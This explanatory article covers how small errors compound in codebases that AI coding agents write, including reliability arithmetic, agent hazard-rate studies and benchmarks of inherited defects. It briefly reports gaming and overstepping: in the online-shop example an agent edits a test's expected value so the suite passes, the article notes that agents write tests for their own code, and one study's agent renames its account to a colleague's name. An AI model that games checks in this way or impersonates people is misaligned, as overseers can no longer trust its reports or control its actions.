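# Compounding error in AI-written codebases: how the reliability of one edit becomes the reliability of a system

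## The argument and the terms it needs

Compounding error in AI-written software is the build-up of small mistakes over many changes to the same program, until changing one part breaks others and fixing the program becomes harder than writing it was. Programmers knew this problem long before AI, from old business software that everyone was afraid to change. It drew new attention in 2026, when AI systems began to write most of the code at some companies, often faster than anyone there could read it.

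Simon Willison's *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) dates the start of the change of pace to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Willison, a programmer who has followed these tools closely, considered it the first model to get most everyday coding problems right without correction. He reported that by October 2026 the code-hosting site GitHub was counting 220 million merged changes a month, three times as many as less than a year before. Anthropic's own engineers and agents merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September.

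### A shop with a discount

A codebase is all the source code of a software project, plus its tests and configuration. The codebase of a small online shop might contain one function (a named piece of code that other code can use) that calculates the price after discount, another that takes payment and a third that pays refunds. An edit is one change accepted into the codebase, whether it affects one line or a thousand. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, a set of changed lines that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the codebase.

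The shop also has a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. One test puts a 100-euro coat in the basket and checks that the customer pays 90 euros after the shop's 10 percent discount.

The owner now asks a coding agent to raise the discount to 20 percent. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. The agent finds the discount function, changes the number, changes the expected price in the test to 80 and runs the test suite, which passes. The next morning a customer returns a coat they bought for 90 euros last week. The refund function recalculates the price with the discount function instead of looking up what the customer paid, so it refunds 80 euros.

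Refunds worked before the edit and fail after it, so this is a regression. The agent did exactly what the owner asked, and no test covered refunding an order placed before the new discount was added.

A careless repair makes things worse. Suppose a second agent receives the complaint, finds the refund function and writes the old 10 percent into it. This resolves the complaint, but customers who bought at the new discount and paid 80 now get 90 back, and the codebase holds two discount rules where the next agent will expect one. The sound repair would have stored the price paid with each order. To choose it, the agent needed to know that a refund should return what the customer paid, which nobody at the shop had written down. Such knowledge is the intent behind the code: what it should do and why someone wrote it that way, as distinct from what it does.

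Teams guard against regressions by keeping old tests. Dan Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how engineers at Centaur, a small processor maker, generally kept any test that had exposed a bug they then fixed. The suite grew until a full run took three months on a large cluster, so engineers ran a selection that took about ten minutes before each edit and ran the rest continuously.

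### Zechner's essay

Mario Zechner made the argument most clearly in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (25 March 2026). He wrote pi, a coding agent that is also the core of the open-source agent OpenClaw. He grants that humans make errors too, and that most of an agent's errors are trivial, such as a useless function, a type that makes no sense, or a second copy of existing code. He worries about what happens when thousands of these errors accumulate and nobody removes them.

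Zechner argues that human programmers make the same error a few times and then stop, because a colleague complains or because they are trying to improve, while an agent starts each task without having learned from the last. He accepts that a file of standing instructions, which the agent reads first, works for particular kinds of error, but someone has to notice an error before writing an instruction against it. Other developers have since built such lessons into the codebase itself. Geoffrey Huntley, whom Willison quotes, wrote a check that rejects any edit that bypasses his diagnostics library and tells the agent which library to use. Such a check prevents almost all repeats of an error, but only if a human has already noticed the error and a mechanical rule can describe it.

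Zechner considers speed the larger difference. A human cannot write 20,000 lines in a few hours, which limits how many errors can enter the codebase in a day. *Superhuman AI coding still makes software worse* (2026) gives a numerical example. Suppose one in ten of a developer's changes causes a defect. An AI that has half that defect rate but submits ten times as many changes produces five defects in the time the developer takes to produce one.

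The sum is right, but it doesn't show that the AI's codebase is worse for the same features. Over the same hundred edits, the AI leaves five defects and the human ten. Speed makes the defects arrive sooner, which does lasting harm if the work of finding and removing them doesn't speed up as well. That work depends on human attention, which is the obvious thing that doesn't speed up. Armin Ronacher, another programmer, had described this in February as a problem of queues in *The Final Bottleneck*, arguing that failures accumulate when input grows faster than throughput. His example was OpenClaw, which then had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. The damage comes when tired maintainers merge pull requests without reading them, not while the requests are waiting.

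Problems also take longer to notice when agents write the code. On an ordinary team, the people who work in bad code suffer from it and eventually clean it up. A developer who only directs agents doesn't notice the problems until a new feature will not fit or a release deletes users' data. By then, Zechner writes, the tests are no help either, because the same agents wrote them. The only check he would trust is trying the product by hand.

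Zechner's last two points concern what an agent knows when it makes an edit. First, agents do not see each other's work, the whole codebase, or all the decisions that people and other agents made earlier. Each decision is therefore local, like the second agent's patch to the shop's refunds. Second, an agent has to find code before it can change or reuse it. Zechner borrows the term "recall" from information retrieval, where it means the share of relevant items that a search finds. He says recall falls as the codebase grows, whether the agent searches by plain text or through a prepared index. He offers no measurements for this claim, but it is important to his argument because it is the only step in the essay that makes an agent less reliable as the codebase grows, while the others only let errors accumulate.

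Zechner calls his impression of worsening software anecdotal and says that buggy products existed before agents. He also says that human-written codebases at large companies end up in the same mess. They take years to get there, and the organisation learns to live with the complexity as it grows, whereas he says two people with agents can get there within weeks. The similarity makes the mechanism more believable, since nothing in it is peculiar to language models. But it also means that a business can still run on a codebase in that state, which fits poorly with his phrase "unrecoverable mess".

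### Six premises

Zechner does not set the argument out in steps. Put that way, and with the points that others have added, it has six premises:

1. Every edit carries some chance of containing an error.
2. Some of these errors escape detection by tests, review and other checks.
3. Errors that have escaped make later edits more likely to fail.
4. Repair cannot keep up with the errors that enter.
5. Nobody has recorded the intent that a repair would need.
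6. Neither more tokens nor better models change this. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, and the number of tokens measures the computation spent on a task.)

Nobody disputes that edits sometimes contain errors, and few dispute that some of those errors escape. For human teams, *Superhuman AI coding still makes software worse* cites survey figures of 5 percent to more than 30 percent of changes containing errors. How many escape depends heavily on the checks. In *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*, Evan Merz (2026), an engineer at a large technology company, complains that agents write many tests of trivial functions and few tests of the things users care about. Luu saw testing work much better at Centaur, which reviewed no code by default, kept about a thousand machines generating and running tests, and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.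 Centaur made processors, and test specialists made up half the engineers, so its record shows what heavy testing can achieve, not what a typical team will get.

Errors compound only if each one raises the odds of the next, which is why the argument depends on premise 3. If old errors had no effect on new edits, a thousand edits that each had a 1% chance of leaving an error would leave about ten, which a team could work through. Zechner argues that errors lead to more errors because duplicated and inconsistent code is harder to search and change. Dex Horthy, who runs the developer-tools company HumanLayer, gives a second reason in the Agentic AI Foundation's September 2026 profile, *Dex Horthy*. He says agents copy the patterns they find in a codebase, so each piece of sloppy code makes more of it likely.

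Premise 4 introduces human attention, and it is weaker than it looks if agents can also do the repairs. Zechner answers that by the time a team asks for repairs, the agents cannot find all the code that needs them. According to the organisers' summary of his later talk, *Building pi in a World of Slop* (Zechner, 2026), a patch that looks right locally can also cause regressions elsewhere.

The essay addresses missing intent only in its remark about decisions that agents never see. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, makes a fuller case. She coached a student team that, by the seventh or eighth week of a project, could not make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. This example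 comes from one classroom, but it illustrates how messy code can be confused with lost understanding, which can happen even when the code is tidy.

Zechner mostly mocks the hope that the next generation of models will fix what this one breaks. Dex Horthy's *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (2026) offers a reason to doubt it. Developers train coding models by rewarding solutions that pass tests, but the harm from bad design appears months later, too late to affect the reward. He thinks using more tokens for review does not help enough, because a model that could recognise good code would have written it already. That last step is doubtful, since people often spot faults in a text that they could not have avoided while writing it. Horthy himself said in June that he could not prove models had failed to improve at maintenance, because good benchmarks were lacking.

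### Agreement on the diagnosis, less on the remedy

Zechner recommends slowing down. He wants developers to limit the code they generate each day to what they can review, and to write the architecture by hand. He would leave agents the tasks that don't require understanding the whole system and whose results the agents can check themselves, with a human as the final judge.

Willison (2026) answered the same day and called the diagnosis "exactly right". He wrote that changes a team would once have weighed for weeks now land in hours, and that the codebase can easily outgrow its owners' ability to reason about it. In the post that quotes Storey, he describes getting lost in his own projects after he had agents add whole features whose code he never reviewed. But he was not convinced that writing code by hand was the best solution. In August he argued that reading every line had never been the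 most effective way to check a change.

Zechner and Willison agree that errors pile up when nobody is checking, but differ over which checks can replace a slow human. Zenity's *AI driven development*, a reply to Zechner on the company's engineering blog, sides with Willison and is more confident than he is. It accepts almost all of Zechner's diagnosis, then proposes written plans and several reviewing agents from different vendors, arguing that human reviewers were never very good at the end of a long day. It reports no defect counts from Zenity's own use of this method. Even the people most committed to agents do not claim that a codebase stays healthy on its own. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, in a comment that Willison reposted in September, listed automated tests, security reviews and refactoring among the company's guardrails for code that Claude writes, and said that without them "you can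 end up with a mess".

### Three claims that people run together

"AI code contains errors", "AI codebases get worse with time" and "AI codebases become unrepairable" are different claims, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that AI code contains errors. Zechner's complaints about memory leaks and glitching interfaces support this claim but little more, since a company can ship a leak and fix it the next day.

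To show that a codebase gets worse, we have to show that later edits fail more often or take more work than earlier ones, such as the five-hundredth compared with the fiftieth, when the requests are equally hard. A growing list of bugs is not enough, because a growing program collects bugs even if every edit is as reliable as the first, so the claim that the codebase gets worse needs premise 3.

The claim that a codebase becomes unrepairable is much stronger, and it also needs premises 4 to 6. An unrepairable codebase has reached collapse, the state in which an average attempt at repair adds at least as many defects as it removes. Among these writers' cases, Horthy's own comes closest. For three or four months from July 2025, HumanLayer let agents work with light supervision and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover. According to the Agentic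 AI Foundation, the result was a system of 30,000 to 40,000 lines with four processes exchanging messages in ways nobody would have designed, and the company archived all of it. That decision shows only that a fresh start looked better than a repair. HumanLayer also has an interest in the story because it sells tools that keep humans in charge of agents, and the agents used 2025 models.

Starting over also takes much less work than it used to. Willison recounts that Jarred Sumner used agents to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another in about eleven days. The move was possible because Bun had a test suite that did not depend on the old code's language, so Sumner could check the new version against it. If a team's agents wrote the tests along with the code, and the team no longer trusts either, it would have no reliable tests to check a rewrite against.

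## From the reliability of one edit to the reliability of a system

Simple arithmetic shows what premises 1 and 2 imply without the other four. The independent-error model assumes that every edit succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before it. Two edits then both succeed with probability p × p, and n edits all succeed with probability pⁿ.

At an error rate of 1%, p is 0.99. Ten edits all succeed about 90% of the time, and 69 edits all succeed half the time. After 1,000 edits, the chance that none contained an error is about 0.004%.

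The chance falls to a level s when pⁿ = s, which gives n = ln(s)/ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm. For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, n is about 69. If e is the per-edit error rate, so that p = 1 − e, then for small e, pⁿ is close to exp(−n × e), where exp is the exponential function. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a short proof that pⁿ never exceeds this approximation, so the approximation is slightly optimistic. It puts the half-way point, where the chance is 50%, at about 0.693/e edits. A tenfold lower error rate therefore allows ten times as many edits before that point, and at an error rate of 0.1% the half-way point is about 693 edits.

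The same formula gives the error rate needed to meet a reliability target. For a 99% chance that 1,000 edits contain no errors, the agent can get at most about one edit in 100,000 wrong.

| Chance that an edit leaves an error | Edits until an error is as likely as not | No error after 100 edits | No error after 1,000 edits | Expected errors after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 0.003% | practically 0 | 100 |
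| 1% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 0.001% | about 69,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

Even at the bottom row's rate of one error in 100,000 edits, the 30,000 merged changes a day that Willison reported for Anthropic would still produce about two errors a week.

### What checks contribute

An error in an edit does no harm to the codebase if a check stops the edit. Let d be the detection rate, the share of faulty edits that tests, review or other checks catch before acceptance. The escape rate, the probability that an edit is accepted with an error in it, is then

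u = e(1 − d)

and the p in pⁿ becomes 1 − u.

If an agent gets one edit in ten wrong and checks catch 90% of the faulty ones, its escape rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors has the same escape rate without any checks. Combining the more reliable agent with the checks lowers the rate to 0.1%.

The last few percentage points of error detection matter most. Raising detection from 0% to 50% halves the escape rate, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. This helps to explain why Centaur, the processor maker with the three-month test suite, kept adding tests long after most teams would have stopped.

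The formula underestimates the share of accepted edits that contain an error, because the agent usually tries again when a check rejects an edit, and the new attempt can also be faulty. If sound edits always pass, the share is e(1 − d)/(1 − ed). In the example, this raises the figure only from 1% to 1.1%, but for an agent that gets half its edits wrong, the figure rises from 5% to 9%.

The other, more serious complication is that checks can miss the same errors. Two checks that each catch 90% of errors let only 1% through if their misses are unrelated. If both miss the same errors, the second check adds nothing and 10% get through. Zechner's complaint that agents write the tests for their own code is about this problem, which also limits what a team can gain by having several agents vote.

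### The half-life of an agent

Much of the recent debate about pⁿ has concerned single long tasks, because the available data cover those. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success.

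Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. An agent may have a constant hazard rate, meaning that it has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, however much of the task it has already done. Like a radioactive atom, the agent would then have a half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

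This is pⁿ with steps so small that a step doesn't need to be defined. The predicted success rate for an hour-long task is the same whether the task is treated as one piece, six ten-minute pieces or sixty one-minute pieces.

METR's data also provide a test of the hypothesis. If it holds, the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise. By the same arithmetic that gave 69 and 693 edits, the 99% horizon should be 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon 1/693. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a human less than a minute.

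Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. Humans did better than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new fit to METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if the parameter is 1 and falls if it is lower. The fitted value was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and it was below 1 for every AI model. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) reports a similar deviation from a constant hazard. From GPT-4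 through Anthropic's Mythos, the 80% horizon has been about 0.2 times the 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it 0.32 times.

Taken at face value, this means that agents are more likely to succeed at long tasks than a constant hazard would predict, but that the tasks they can do with high reliability are shorter. With a Weibull value of 0.6, the agent with the one-hour horizon is 99% reliable only up to about three seconds of human work, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard. Neither figure deserves much weight, because Ord points out that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the Weibull's.

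A deeper problem is that these curves can show a falling hazard even when the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose that an agent gets through each hour with probability 90% on half of all tasks and 10% on the other half. One-hour tasks succeed 50% of the time on average, so a constant hazard would seem to imply 25% for two-hour tasks. The true figure is the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%. The agent appears to become more reliable as it works, but only because most of its successes are on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved in general that the usual curves are compatible with a constant or even a rising hazard inside each task.

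Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information, because if tasks differ a lot in difficulty, two attempts at one task will tend to end the same way. Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way and found no evidence that the hazard falls. For each of the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested a rising hazard.

But that result also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this by having Qwen3-8B, a small open model, work through chains of simple sums, where each step used the previous answer and two numbers from lists in the prompt. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists, although these added only 144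 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Neither model was editing code, so the experiment doesn't measure how large the effect is in software. It does show that the same step can have a different error rate when it is part of a longer task.

### Steps, dependence and recovery

The constant-hazard version doesn't require a definition of a step, but using pⁿ directly does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague for the location of some code. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else and waited for an answer until the run ended. The agent took 98 actions, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent, so n could be 98 or 2. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses neither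 count. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so that repeated failures don't make a task longer.

The choice of how many short tasks a long task counts as can reverse a finding. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks and concluded that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. Counting a long task as four short ones, they predicted a success rate of 33% on long tasks and observed 22%. But they define a short task as one that takes a human at most five minutes and a long task as one that takes at least thirty, so by human time a long task is worth at least six short ones. Using six lowers the prediction to 19%, slightly below the observed rate. The three strongest models completed about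 80% of tasks longer than two hours. Two hours is twenty-four five-minute tasks, and at these models' short-task success rate of about 93%, independent errors would predict only about 17%.

Edits are a better unit than an agent's actions because accepting a change is a definite event, but they still vary in size. An agent with a 10% error rate on large edits could split each into ten small ones with an error rate of about 1% each and be no more reliable. A team comparing two agents' error rates therefore has to compare edits of similar size.

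Critics most often attack the assumption of independence. In software tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. *FeatureArc* (2026) found a large gap of the same kind between whole stages of development. Part of such a gap comes from differences in difficulty, because a hard task produces more wrong steps throughout. But suppose that earlier errors cause the whole gap.

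The chance of a perfect run doesn't change. A run without errors never contains a step that follows an error, so only the 3.0% rate applies, and the probability that twenty steps after a correct start all succeed is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, which equals pⁿ. But runs that go wrong contain more errors. Over a long series of steps, the two rates together produce about 48 errors per 1,000 steps instead of 30.

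A good fit to pⁿ is therefore poor evidence that errors are independent. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on synthetic tasks and found that geometric decay, the shape of pⁿ, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the same experiments, step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. The two results are compatible if most of the later mistakes happen in runs that have already gone wrong.

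The formula also assumes that nobody ever repairs an error, but agents do repair some of their own. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, on tasks that required many tool calls, later recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps and corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had any. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, which covers several kinds of agent, found that 69.5% of runs never recovered after a first mistake.

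Agents often have the information they need to catch an error but still fail to recover from it. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs in full. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. They studied only failed runs, so these figures leave out runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and fixed it in time.

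Repair enters the arithmetic in the same way as detection. If a share r of the escaped errors is repaired before it does harm, the rate that matters is u(1 − r). With r at 18.7%, the half-way point moves only from 69 edits to 85. But a codebase offers more chances for repair than a single run. Mistakes left in a run when it ends can no longer be kept from affecting its result, whereas someone can fix a bug in a codebase a week or a year after it was introduced.

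### Why a codebase is not a chain

Most software that people use every day contains known bugs and still works, so a single error does not usually ruin a program. If it did, there would be no large programs. At an error rate of 10% per edit, which is within the range that surveys found for human developers, a project without checks would have an even chance of ruin by its seventh edit.

pⁿ gives the chance of perfection, and for most codebases perfection is the wrong target. At an escape rate of 1%, 1,000 edits are almost certain to leave an error somewhere, which makes the codebase sound lost. But the expected number is only ten, perhaps a few days' work. If the errors are independent, the actual number will lie between five and sixteen about 94% of the time. Expected errors also grow in proportion to the number of edits. There is no point at which they suddenly explode, at least until errors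 begin to cause other errors.

Whether ten errors are tolerable depends on where they are. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, contrast a hundred independent renamings with a migration that changes a database's schema, then the code that stores data, then the interface that other programs use, and finally those programs. The renamings are more work, but none depends on another. If each succeeds 99% of the time, all hundred succeed only 37% of the time, but the expected damage is one wrong name. If each of the migration's four stages succeeds 90% of the time, the whole migration succeeds 66% of the time, but a mistake in the schema can spoil everything built on it.

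Most edits to a real codebase fall somewhere between these two cases. In the online shop, a misaligned button affects one page, while a wrong discount function affects prices and refunds. For most purposes, expected harm is therefore a better measure than pⁿ. It equals the number of edits times the escape rate times the average harm from an escaped error. A team that halves its escape rate may still be worse off if the remaining errors are in the code that takes payments.

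The chain is still the right model for some properties. An attacker needs only one hole, so a single edit that exposes the customer database makes a program insecure even if the other 999 edits are safe. Similarly, a single edit that irreversibly deletes data is enough to cause the harm. These cases depend on the chance of making no errors at all, so the table's requirement of one error in 100,000 edits is a realistic measure of how difficult they are. A team can apply that standard to a small part of the codebase and accept ordinary bugs elsewhere.

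### The horizon residual

The independent-error model is still useful as a baseline because it gives the failure rate to expect from the error rates of the individual steps alone. Peng and colleagues at Tencent propose a measurement based on it. An agent would first do each stage of a long task separately, from a clean starting point, and the success rates would be multiplied to predict its success on the whole task. The same agent would then do the whole task in one run. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio of predicted to observed success.

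In their example, a coding agent has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.8⁴, or 41%, so an agent that completes all four 41% of the time shows no special weakness on long tasks. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero would mean the prediction was right, and a negative one would mean the agent did better than predicted.

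Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons why success might fall as tasks get longer:

- **More steps.** Each step is as easy as before, but more of them have to succeed. Multiplying the separate success rates already accounts for this.
- **Harder steps.** Long tasks may contain more difficult or more ambiguous work. To rule this out, an experimenter has to compare steps of equal difficulty.
- **Dependence on history.** Earlier work makes later work harder, because the agent has more text to keep track of or because its own edits have left the code in a worse state. To test for this, the experimenter can give the agent the same step with its full history, with a shortened history or with repaired code.

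Only dependence on history would support the compounding argument, since premise 3 says that escaped errors make later edits fail. The prediction and the observation that define the residual both multiply the chances of passing each stage given that the agent has passed all the earlier ones, so a stage that the agent visibly failed cannot explain a later shortfall. If earlier mistakes are the cause, they must have passed the checks at the time.

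Measuring the residual takes many runs. With 50 attempts at each of the four repairs and 50 at the whole task, the residual of 1.41 nats has a margin of error of about ±0.9, according to Peng and colleagues' approximate formula. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the whole task, where 10% success means five successful runs. They also warn that two reasonable ways of choosing the starting points could give residuals of opposite sign. Their paper is a proposal and the four repairs are invented, so neither shows how large the residual is in practice.

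*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected tasks, in which an agent had to call other programs over the web and report a result. On chains of 20, the models' success rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their success rates on the separate tasks.

Part of that gap comes from the grading. Each separate task required a final answer in a fixed format, while a chain required only one such answer at the end, and agents failed most often at this step. In 77% of the failed runs on chains that at least one model could solve, the agent had done all the work correctly and got only the final report wrong. Multiplying the 20 separate success rates counts that risk 20 times. The last task in a chain also depended on only some of the earlier ones, and a typical successful run needed just 14 calls. A codebase whose parts are mostly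 independent would be more reliable than pⁿ predicts for the same reason.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They report deviations that a smooth curve cannot capture. In a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery or forgot an order, then got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. The survey concludes that outcomes tend to be either fine or disastrous. That conclusion rests largely on one simulation, which is thin evidence, but if it also holds for codebases, an average success rate will describe few actual projects. A team would need to know what makes a project go from fine to disastrous, and the survey found no reliable way to predict that change.

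## How an unnoticed error makes later edits fail

An unnoticed error can turn a healthy project into a failing one. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from unidiff, a Python library for reading lists of changed lines. An agent had to add a function that accepts such a list as plain text. It split the text into lines but lost the line endings, so the edit failed tests that the agent could not see. Its next task was to let the library's main class accept plain text too. The agent found its earlier function, copied the line-splitting code and failed again. When the same agent started the second task from the developers' version of the first, it succeeded.

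The lost line endings are an inherited defect, an error left by an earlier edit that makes a later edit fail. In a regression, the new edit itself breaks something that worked, but a regression that nobody repairs becomes an inherited defect for later edits. For example, if an agent later adds returns by post to the online shop and uses the refund function that the discount edit broke, the new feature refunds the wrong amount even if the agent's own code is correct.

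Later edits can also fail because the tasks are harder. To separate this cause from earlier errors, researchers can run an agent on the same task in correct code and in the code that earlier edits left behind. They need many pairs of runs, because an agent can succeed in one run and fail in the other by luck.

### Ten agents and 73 growing features

*FeatureArc*, from Tencent, shows what happens when an agent keeps extending its own work and nobody comments on it. The researchers took 73 features from the histories of 53 open-source projects and divided each feature into 2 to 10 stages, in the order developers had built it. In one example, the first stage adds a command that starts a job, the second adds one that also waits for the job to finish, and the third lets jobs take files as input. In a typical stage, the original developers changed 426 lines, not counting tests.

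For each stage, the agent received a description of the required behaviour and the exact function names to use, and had up to four hours. Hidden tests then checked the new behaviour and the behaviour that should have stayed the same. Another set of hidden tests checked the whole feature at the end. The agent received no feedback on its results, and its changes stayed in place even when a stage failed. It kept its conversation history from one stage to the next.

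The ten agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs and delivered a working feature in 28.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%, and the weakest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 52.1% to 17.8%. This drop is little evidence that early errors make later edits fail, because even when errors are independent, the chance of passing n stages, each with probability p, is pⁿ, which falls as n grows.

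Agents passed the tests of new behaviour at the next stage 70.2% of the time if they had passed the previous stage, and 22.6% of the time if they had failed it. Once a run had failed a stage, it failed an average of 85.1% of its remaining stages. Of the 525 runs with a failed stage, 14 still ended with a working feature.

To allow for differences in difficulty, *FeatureArc* also compares agents at the same stage of the same feature, where they succeeded 72.6% of the time after a pass and 29.0% after a failure. The agents that had passed were presumably better on average, but differences in ability can hardly explain the whole average gap of 44 percentage points, because the best and worst of the ten agents differed by only 31 points in their success rates at the first stage.

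Three language models also read the records of the failed stages to find causes. By majority vote, they traced 72.9% of the failures after the first stage to a defect from an earlier stage. One researcher labelled 90 stages without seeing the models' answers and reached the same answer on all 90. By contrast, agents rarely broke behaviour that had already passed its tests.

However, the earlier defect fully explained 47.1% of the later failures, while the rest had at least partly a new cause. For example, if the command that starts a job is broken, the command that starts a job and waits will also fail, however well the agent writes it. A single repair fixes both, so a team that counts failures will overestimate the number of repairs it needs.

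*FeatureArc* found little sign that agents do worse at later stages simply because the session has become long. When every earlier stage had passed, agents' pass rates at each stage from the second onward were between 66.6% and 77.7%, with no downward trend. Only good agents on manageable features get that far without a failure, so the flat trend could hide a small decline. Agents that had to compress their conversation history did 5 or 6 points worse than those that did not, and those with the longest accumulated instructions did about 6 points worse than those with moderately long ones. Both differences are much smaller than the 48-point gap between stages that follow a pass and stages that follow a failure.

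### The same bug in two codebases

In *CHAINSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) had the same model attempt the same bug in two versions of a codebase. They collected 304 bugs from 54 Python projects and arranged them in 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long, in which the fixes touched overlapping code. The model attempted each bug once in a codebase where the developers had fixed all the earlier bugs in the chain, and once on top of its own earlier edits.

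Seven models, each tested with three methods of handling long conversations, solved an average of 58.9% of the bugs in the correct codebase and 36.5% in the codebase left by their own earlier edits. All 21 combinations did worse in their own codebase. On the first bug of a chain, where the two codebases are identical, GPT-5.5 solved 61.2% in the correct-codebase condition and 62.5% in the other. On the third bug, it solved 75.9% in the correct codebase and 28.2% in its own. Success in the correct codebase rose along the chain, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves.

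Jin and colleagues call a failure a chain error if the model fails to fix a bug in its own codebase but fixes the same bug in the correct one. With the simplest method of handling conversations, models failed 663 times on the second and third bugs, and 318 of these failures (48%) were chain errors. In the other 345 cases, the models also failed in the correct codebase, so an inherited defect isn't needed to explain those failures. Chain errors made up 43% of failures on the second bug and 52% on the third.

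The figure of 318 is probably too high, because models do not give the same result every time. A model that can fix a bug in half of its attempts will sometimes succeed in the correct codebase and fail in its own by chance. The opposite also happens, and a fair estimate would subtract those cases. In their own experiment, Pan and colleagues found that agents completed 346 tasks only when they started from the developers' code, and 66 only when they started from their own code.

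The success rate on whole chains fell only slightly, from 20.0% in the correct codebase to 17.0% in the models' own. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the chance of a perfect run is the same whether or not errors cause other errors.

The size of the effect is less certain than the main results suggest. They put success in the models' own codebases at 36.5%, but a breakdown by source in the appendix shows at least 37% for every group of bugs, so the average cannot be 36.5%. Weighted by the number of chains in each group, the appendix figures average about 57% in the correct codebase and 49% in the models' own, a gap of 8 points instead of 22. Jin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

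The smaller gap is closer to what Pan and colleagues found. They built 100 series of three tasks from 50 Python projects and tested five coding systems, each with two models. Each agent did every later task both from the developers' code and from its own earlier code. Success on the new task was 5.6 points lower when agents started from their own code. When the tests of earlier tasks also had to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, success was 1.8 points higher in the runs where agents went on to build on their own code.

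Their tasks were small, with a median of 17 changed lines in the developers' version, and 55 of the 200 later tasks did not depend on the earlier ones. In *FeatureArc*, every stage extends the same feature, and on average, earlier stages also changed more than half of the files that a later stage changes. An inherited defect should do more harm when the next edit uses more of the faulty code, so a larger effect in *FeatureArc* is plausible.

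Pan and colleagues also show that comparing tasks that follow a failure with tasks that follow a success is misleading. Even when agents started from the developers' code, they resolved only 23.7% of the tasks that came after their own faulty work, against 54.3% of those that came after sound work. The 31-point gap exists because some projects are harder than others, not because of inherited code.

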